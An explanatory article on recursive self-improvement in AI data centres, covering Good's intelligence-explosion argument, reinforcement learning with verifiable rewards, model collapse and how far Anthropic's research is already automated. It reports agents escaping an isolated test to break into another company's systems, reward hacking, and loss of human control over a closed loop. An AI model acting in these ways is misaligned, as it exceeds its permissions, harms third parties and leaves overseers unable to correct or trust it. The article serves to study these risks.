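# Recursive self-improvement in AI data centres and the loss of human control

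## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. It was a thought experiment for decades, but it has become a practical matter because AI developers now leave most of their own programming to AI, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (R&D is research and development). Some researchers, including several at those companies, think the process could eventually run inside large data centres without human labour, that it would then speed up, and that people could lose control of the resulting systems. Others expect chip shortages, slow organisations, or the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas to limit it.

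### Good's argument

The standard form of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind and make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make.

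Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes a condition Good attached to that last claim, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The worry about control is therefore as old as the argument. Good wrongly expected the machine by 2000. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks more plausible, since today's leading models are neural networks.

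In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks Good's reasoning into three premises, which makes it easier to attack. The first is that AI at least as intelligent as an average person will exist. The second is that, soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using a capacity it has, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination, or active prevention. Read this way, Good's reasoning supports a claim about capacities. A series of ever better machines follows only if each machine does what it is capable of, and the reasoning does not show whether anyone would let it or could stop it.

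Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and the two are logically independent, so either could happen without the other. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and AI systems become the designers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after it six months, then three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers accepts that this is physically impossible, but neither speed nor intelligence need stop near the human level.

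Good's version has a gap that matters more now than it did in 1965. It goes straight from being able to design a better machine to having one, although building one also takes chips, electricity, experiments and time. It also assumes a machine that beats people at everything, which is more than the argument needs. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) puts the critical milestone lower, at systems that can do the work of today's AI researchers. Such systems could still be poor at law or plumbing.

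### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Associated Press found that leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Some mean any use of AI to help improve models, while others mean AI doing all of the work by itself. In the first sense, it has been happening for years, as developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, records even looser uses of the term, including for a model that only revises its own answer.

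AI's role in AI research can be divided into three grades. In the lowest, AI drafts snippets of code or finds bugs, and people do the research. In the middle grade, AI systems do most of the work, while people choose the goals and judge the results. In the highest, the closed loop, AI systems design, train and test their successors without needing people for any step. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes much the same progression at the company. Staff pasted in snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then handed whole files to coding agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps), and now leave hours of work to agents that delegate to other agents. The essay gives the date for "closing the loop" as "20XX?".

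In that definition, "necessary" means that the loop is closed if the work would carry on without people's labour. People may still watch the loop, and may even sign off each stage.

Automation alone does not make the process recursive in a strong sense. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a similar distinction from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Weak recursive self-improvement, such as an automated search for better neural network designs, optimises performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement makes the system better at improving, and as of July 2026 no deployed system had convincingly reached it. These distinctions are independent of the three grades, because a company could remove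 every person from the loop and still find that each round gained less than the one before.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a structural sense, to mean that AI improves the process that produces AI. The word doesn't imply a single machine rewriting its own mind. One model may write the training code for a different model, generate that model's training data, or work alongside it as a specialist in a larger team.

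### Inside a frontier data centre

The loop would run in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that can work together on one calculation. A frontier data centre serves the most capable models. Its basic resource is computing power, or compute, which developers use in three ways.

Developers use training compute to produce a model. The chips repeatedly adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data or earn a reward. The longest training runs can take three months or more. Developers use experiment compute to find out what to train. They try ideas at small scale, compare variants, and drop most of them before committing to a large run. Inference compute runs an existing model, for example to answer customers or write code for the next model.

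The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing an AI model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went on final training runs for released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate) and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a long training run does, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its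 2025 budget, according to the research group Epoch AI.

The three uses overlap. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. The model must first produce those attempts, so a good part of the training is inference.

An automated researcher would need at least two of the three. It would use inference compute to think and experiment compute to test its ideas. Doubling the number of automated researchers does not double the number of experiments they can run, and chips used to run the researchers are unavailable for experiments. Companies also need chips to serve customers. In 10 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, researchers brought up the choice between using chips to sell access to a model and keeping them for internal research. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in AI researchers' salaries.

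The best-known image of such a workforce comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, summed up "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The idea is that a company can use the chips that trained a model to run copies of it. Amodei expected clusters of about 2027 to be large enough to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

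Chan and colleagues have since estimated how many AI researchers a real company, OpenAI, could run. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's, and they leave no inference compute for customers. They also don't account for how many experiments the AI researchers could run, or how often they would duplicate one another's work.

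In the same essay, Amodei argued that such a country could not transform the world within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time however clever the planner is. Amodei guessed that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By January 2026, Amodei was using the phrase as a warning, saying that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century (Fortune, 2026).

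### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the modern argument runs as follows.

1. **Compute supplies what AI learns from.** Models used to learn mostly from text and demonstrations that people had produced. More and more, they learn from material that computers generate and check, such as a model's own attempts at a programming task, scored by whether the program works.
2. **AI systems take over AI research.** They write the code and run the experiments, and eventually decide which experiments are worth running.
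3. **The loop accelerates.** Better systems do research faster, and so the next improvement arrives sooner.
4. **Human involvement shrinks.** People become the slowest part of the process, and competition gives companies a reason to take them out of it.
5. **People lose control.** They can no longer reliably correct, redirect or stop the systems.

Anthropic has published the clearest recent statement of the middle steps, in which Favaro and Clark describe three futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still set directions and judge results. The company gets much faster, but only up to a point, because the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the whole (Amdahl's law). This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. In the third, the self-improvement loop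 closes and that limit disappears. The pace of AI development would then be "determined entirely by the availability of compute", or by how quickly the systems found ways to use compute more efficiently. People would move to overseeing and checking a "virtual lab" that AI systems ran.

This forecast is hedged, and it comes from a company with a direct interest in the subject. Favaro and Clark think the second future is the most likely of the three on present evidence. They call full recursive self-improvement possible but not inevitable, and present loss of control as one way the third future could go. Another is that the models are aligned (they pursue what their developers intend) well enough to solve the remaining safety problems themselves.

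Some of the five steps could hold even if others fail. The first is most plausible where a computer can check an answer quickly, as in programming and mathematics, and much less plausible in biology, where checking may require a slow experiment on living cells. The second depends on AI systems learning to judge which problems matter, and Anthropic still saw large gaps in that ability in mid-2026. The third requires the supply of research labour to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find.

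The fifth step depends less on the third than the numbering suggests. A fast loop would leave people less time to notice mistakes, but Chan and colleagues treat the weakening of oversight as a separate risk. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to spot problems and lose the expertise to fix them. This could happen even if research progressed at an ordinary pace, so someone who doubts the intelligence explosion still has a reason to consider the fourth and fifth steps.

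### Two kinds of autonomy

The argument is easiest to get wrong in moving from the fourth step to the fifth, because "autonomous" has two meanings. Development autonomy is the ability of AI systems to keep improving without human labour. Autonomy from authority is their ability to disobey the people responsible for them or to act without those people's permission.

A closed loop has development autonomy by definition, but it need not have any autonomy from authority. A company's AI systems might design, train and test each new model with no help from staff, while the company still owns the chips and pays for the electricity. The company can require approval before each large training run, keep the systems off the internet, and go back to an older model if it dislikes the new one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone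 does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Conversely, AI agents can escape authority without any development autonomy. In 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The escape was temporary, and the agents were not building their successors.

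The argument needs further premises to get from the first kind of autonomy to the second. The systems must have some tendency to act outside their permissions, perhaps one inherited from earlier systems. They must have access to the networks, money or machines that would let them do so. And the people in charge must fail to notice, or notice and be unable or unwilling to act. Development autonomy affects this last condition most directly. A company that no longer understands how its models come about may keep the formal right to stop them but have little idea when to use it. Competition may also make stopping them expensive.

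A statement by scientists who met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposes an international rule that would forbid any AI system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule would require people both to authorise the work and to help do it. A company could easily keep authorising the work after people had stopped helping with it.

### What AI researchers expect

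Field and colleagues put these questions to 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. They had invited 182. Of those interviewed, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two were at nonprofits.

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected AI to get very good at programming first and then to become more autonomous, until it could do research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would speed up all the others. In 17 interviews, people feared that development would outrun our ability to understand or control it, which is close to the fifth step of the argument. Six interviewees worried that power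 would become concentrated in whichever company or country automated AI research first.

Field and colleagues also report that 17 of 25 people thought companies would increasingly keep their best research systems for internal or government use. Their more detailed count shows less agreement. Of the 20 people who took a clear position, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. Almost all favoured more transparency as a remedy, but they disagreed about "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objection was that defining such a limit more precisely makes it less relevant to the danger it stands for.

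These interviews don't show what share of AI researchers in general hold these views, because the sample was not random. The team found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others by asking earlier participants for names. One person devised the categories for sorting the answers, and the interviews predate the rapid automation of 2026. The study is more useful as a record of the participants' reasons and disagreements.

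The main disagreement was between researchers at companies and those at universities. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more doubtful about explosive growth. Company researchers said they had seen up close one sceptical prediction after another fail. Sceptics replied that the companies have investors to please and tend to attract believers. One academic said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

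The two camps were closer on the technical obstacles than that suggests. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce any number of ideas. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. A scientist at one of the frontier companies saw no barrier except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

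## How AI learning came to depend on compute more than on human work

The argument starts from the claim that computers now supply much of what AI systems learn from, which is true of only some parts of training. A language model learns first from text that people wrote, then from demonstrations and ratings that people produced for training, and then from its own attempts at problems, which a program grades. Compute has replaced the most human work in this last stage.

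### Text that people wrote

In pre-training, developers feed a model trillions of tokens (each about 0.8 of an English word on average) and adjust it until it predicts each next token well. This takes an enormous amount of compute, but the compute extracts patterns from human writing and cannot replace it, and the supply of human writing is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They thought it 80% likely that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

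The date when the text runs out depends on how developers build their models. Many train a small model on more text than is ideal for the training budget, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a fivefold excess would use up the text by 2027, and a hundredfold excess by 2025. Their forecasts have changed before, which is a reason not to rely on any single year. In 2022 they predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They then learned that carefully filtered web pages can work better than books and papers, and that a model can train usefully on the same text several times. Together these findings raised their estimate of the available text at least tenfold.

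Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues thought this might improve models as much as up to 100 times more training compute would, before the gains levelled off. Chan and colleagues rely on the same projection when they warn that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

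### Demonstrations and ratings

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text well but answers questions poorly. Developers used to fix this mostly with human labour. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its answers. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their preferences and scored further answers in their place. iFeng's *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026), a Chinese feature, credits ChatGPT's fluency partly to thousands of workers at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote what a helpful assistant would say and graded its best replies.

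The reward model had already replaced some human labour with compute, since a model trained on a fixed number of human ratings could score any number of outputs. But imitating people limits how much a model can learn. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that the solutions people write often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model would most need to learn.

### Attempts that a program can mark

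Game-playing programs had shown an alternative years earlier. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself, and training favoured the moves that led to wins. It mastered chess in four hours, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Self-play uses compute both to generate games and to score them, which works because the rules of chess are complete and a computer can apply them instantly.

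For language models, verifiable rewards took the place of the rules. A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a final answer matches the known one. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose training Guo and colleagues described in Nature in 2025. Their main experiment used an earlier version, R1-Zero, which went from pre-training to reinforcement learning without any demonstrations.

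Each of R1-Zero's attempts could earn two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following a required layout. The team sampled 16 attempts at each question and used 32 questions per training step, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's. During training, its answers grew longer and it re-examined its own working more often.

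The run used 512 chips for about 198 hours, at a cost of $202,000 according to the supplement to the Nature paper. That figure excludes the cost of training the base model, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues think the model learned from the mathematics and code in that text how to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, and the team could not rule out that the text included reworded test questions. R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence that automatic checks can replace human demonstrations in mathematics and code, but not that they can replace human text.

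### The group-relative update

The rule that turns marks into learning is short. For each question, the model produces a group of G attempts, and attempt i earns a reward rᵢ. The attempt's advantage, Aᵢ, measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for differing too much from an earlier version of itself.

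Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the other 6 receive 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only 1 attempt had succeeded, it would have scored about +2.65, so the update reinforces rare successes most strongly. No person takes part in the calculation. An older method needed a second large network to estimate how well each attempt should have gone, and the group average replaces that network.

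If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, and the standard deviation is also 0. Training software treats the resulting 0/0 as 0, so every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing about the problem, even though the chips have done just as much computation. The same happens if all 8 succeed.

More attempts help only if the model has some chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then all K attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^K. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the example of p = 0.1 and K = 16, where 18.5% of groups carry no signal. At p = 0.001, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of one success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with p at or near 0 a "dead zone". *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse when a larger share of their training problems had no successful attempts (a correlation of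 −0.86). But weaker models fail more often anyway, so the correlation doesn't show which caused which.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that cleverer algorithms did not get round this. They asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each, a task it never got right. Four training methods all failed, including one that rewards variety and two that try to give credit for intermediate steps. The credit for steps depended on some attempt eventually succeeding. Training worked when they kept the basic algorithm and mixed in easier networks, with five branches of five points each.

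Only some kinds of easier problem helped. Networks with only two branches taught the model to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, while those with very short branches taught it to look the answer up without searching. The experiment used one small model and one puzzle, but the obstacle comes from the update rule, so larger models should face it on harder problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* avoids the obstacle differently, by starting the model partway through a reference solution. Easier problems and partial solutions both add information that extra attempts alone would not have produced.

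For a 2026 Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and the startups that sell them training tasks. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Compute therefore produces learning only when tasks are neither too hard nor too easy for the model, so the tasks must get harder as the model improves.

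### Material that AI systems make

Where a program can check answers, a model can also generate training data. The model writes many solutions, the program discards the wrong ones, and the next version of the model learns from the rest. DeepSeek produced about 600,000 reasoning examples for the final R1, mostly this way, and added about 200,000 examples on writing, translation and other subjects.

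AI systems can write part of the check as well. DeepSeek had 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, so it had an earlier model write programs to generate tests. According to the supplement, the team then used past contest submissions to decide which tests to trust. It threw out tests that contradicted correct submissions and kept those that exposed flaws in incorrect ones.

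To train models for office work and software engineering, companies need environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. AI systems can now build these quickly, but quality remains a problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful" (vibe coding means letting AI write a program with little checking). Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for frontier developers, told Transformer that the need for human expertise heavily limits the work, and that rushing it will "just produce slop".

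If no exact check exists, another model can grade the answers. DeepSeek used its V3 model to compare some answers with reference answers. V3 also chose the better of two replies to general questions, judging each pair four times with the replies in random order, and DeepSeek used 66,000 such pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness. This replaces much of the human rating, but the scores become less trustworthy as training goes on. In one run, the reward model's score kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming contests. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. DeepSeek therefore used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. A flawed grader limits how much compute a developer can usefully spend on training against it, no matter how many chips are available.

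### Model collapse

Training on AI output can also make models worse, an effect researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in a 2024 Nature paper, and *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (Engineering87 blog, 2026) summarises their work. When each generation of a model learns from the output of the last, rare cases disappear first, because the model seldom produces them. Later generations become more uniform, more confident and increasingly wrong about the missing cases.

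A simulation on the blog reduces the process to a few lines of code. It draws 60 numbers from a bell curve, estimates the curve's centre and variance from them, draws 60 new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeats. Each round leaves on average 59/60 of the previous variance, so about half remains after 40 rounds and about a thousandth after 400.

Collapse happens because no outside data enters the loop. Fresh human data is the direct remedy, but in the simulation, about 10% of real data in each round only slows the decline. Engineering87 adds that guarantees of stability require an accurate first model and a high share of clean data in every round.

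A reliable check brings in outside information too, since the model does not decide whether its program passes the tests. This helps explain how DeepSeek could train a strong model, R1, on hundreds of thousands of AI-written solutions. Filtering removes wrong answers, but it cannot bring back a kind of answer that the model has stopped producing. Collapse is therefore a serious threat to a loop that trains on unchecked text and a smaller one to a loop that trains on tested code, provided that somebody keeps the problems varied.

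### What people still supply

In subjects where answers can be checked reliably, people write far fewer answers for models to copy, but they still choose most of the problems. For example, DeepSeek's roughly 80,000 checkable problems came largely from examinations, programming contests, textbooks and websites. People also build or approve the checks, and they take measurements when an answer can only be tested in the physical world. For work such as financial analysis or advertising copy, where no program can tell good from bad, companies pay professionals to write rubrics, which list in detail what a good answer must contain. An AI grader can then apply the rubric to any number of attempts.

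Developers already spend more on compute than on this labour. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, a startup in the same business, estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each task. The most complex software tasks can cost $20,000, far more than that compute, but they are rare. Transformer estimates that the industry spends billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute.

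AI learning depends on compute more than it used to, but AI companies are also buying more human work than before. Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Zhidongxi (2026), in *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, adds that about 91% of this came from companies developing AI models and that Mercor pays around two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. PYMNTS (2026), in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, reports that recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as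 models become more capable. Foody is selling that knowledge, but Mercor's revenue fits his claim.

The checks that people build are often poor. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real programming problems, scored a model's code by running tests on it. OpenAI stopped using it in 2026. *The Ferocious AI Data Companies* (Huang and Wang, 2026), an article from the Chinese publication 硅星人Pro, reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems that reviewers examined had substantial faults. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that the main obstacle to growth was managing experts and checking their work, which was harder than finding them.

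### The data objection

Sceptics of a fast intelligence explosion argue that these human inputs will set its pace. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, told the publication Transformer that AI research requires many skills, from designing experiments to running computer clusters the size of small cities. Much of the relevant knowledge, he argued, is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Reed imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, he expected that developers would need months of recordings, that their first attempt to learn from them would fail, and that many such delays would add up to years.

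Synthetic data may not help here, because a model that does not understand a messy workplace cannot simulate one well enough to learn from it. The precedent sceptics favour is self-driving cars. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose case study Transformer cites, point out that the cars took decades to develop along a path similar to AlphaZero's. Safety and practical limits slowed every round of learning on real roads.

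Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, replies that future systems may need much less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. Such efficient learning is therefore possible, but AI researchers, human or automated, may not discover how to do it soon.

A more immediate reply is that the loop can begin with AI research, much of which happens entirely on computers, rather than with cars or chip factories. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI agent can change a training program, run it, and measure whether the resulting model has improved. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI companies can generate all the data they need to automate their own software work, and can observe their own staff doing it. Reed's objection applies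 less to this work than to running an organisation or making chips. Even so, the tests use scarce compute, and a quick result does not show which problem was worth working on.

### How far the premise holds

Mathematics and contest programming are the clearest cases of AI learning that depends more on compute than on human work. The model attempts problems, a program marks the attempts, and human demonstrations are optional. But DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it found them too difficult to mark. Proof-checking software can mark a proof if the model writes it in a formal language.

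Automated tests can partly check everyday software engineering, but they can take a long time to run. Guo and colleagues said they did little reinforcement learning on such tasks for this reason, and DeepSeek's R1 was not much better at them than the company's earlier model. AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, so slow tests evidently made this training harder but didn't prevent it. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good design, and design quality is harder to turn into a reward.

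In writing, law and other professional work, models use compute to generate attempts and grade them against a standard that people set. Skills learned from problems with checkable answers transfer only partly to this work. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness in which another model picks the better of two replies, R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons. The final R1 won 87.6%, after DeepSeek had added general examples and preference rewards to the training.

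The premise that AI learning depends mainly on compute barely holds in biology and chip technology, because the answers come from experiments that no data centre can run. In an example from Transformer, an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Chip specialists also often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies, so Forethought expects chip research to be automated later than AI software.

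AI research falls between these cases. A developer can quickly measure whether a change makes training cheaper or raises a coding score, but has no comparably fast and reliable way to check whether the new model is more truthful or will behave well in situations nobody tested. This difference could matter more with each round of self-improvement. Engineering87 describes a 2026 workshop paper, *SAHOO*, which found that a model repeatedly improving itself can get better at writing code while becoming less truthful.

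## How much AI research is already automated

AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies and run many of the experiments, but people still choose most of the research topics. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has measured its own work in several ways. The company went public in November 2026, so it had a commercial reason to show how much Claude can do. AI systems have shown narrower abilities in outside tests, but those tests cover fewer kinds of work.

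### Writing the code

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic put the share above 80%. In October, the news site Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported that the share was over 90% in September.

Part of the apparent rise between these two figures could come from a change in what Anthropic counts. The 80% covers only production code, and it is a cautious estimate because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and some of the other lines came from automatic tools. By June, Anthropic's leaders were already publicly estimating 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

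The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic said even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Neither figure measures how much the extra code speeds up research.

Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether coding sessions succeed. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly finished the task and nobody had to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take a person two to three days. Many of its staff thought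 Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Programming is only part of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a broader measure and published the first results in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from a sample of work records, Slack messages and documents from July 2026. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories, some of which were subcategories of others. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

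The grades follow Epoch AI's proposed scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction, and people only supervise.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. None of the work reached AL5, so the loop was not closed in any measured category.

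The 26% figure depends on a Claude model's ratings, which may be biased in Claude's favour. It also doesn't measure how important the tasks are. A company could automate a quarter of its research work and still rely on people for all the work that determines whether the next model is any good. The increase since February is more informative, because that bias would have raised both figures, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

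### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains what a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI if its employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and time spent thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Claude was helping that much.

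Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in February, finding the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. By October, Anthropic staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls reported an average speed-up of about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

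Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

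The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. A company's main training code has far less room for improvement than a test exercise, so the 52-fold result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same code. It shows that AI can now outperform a skilled researcher when the goal is fixed and each attempt takes little time to score.

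Models have also become good at reproducing published research. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. This is a useful research skill, but someone else has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

### Choosing the next step

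Anthropic has tested whether Claude can decide what to try next, as researchers constantly have to. The company went through sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model was doing badly on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done.

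The judge preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher's decision could have been better. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

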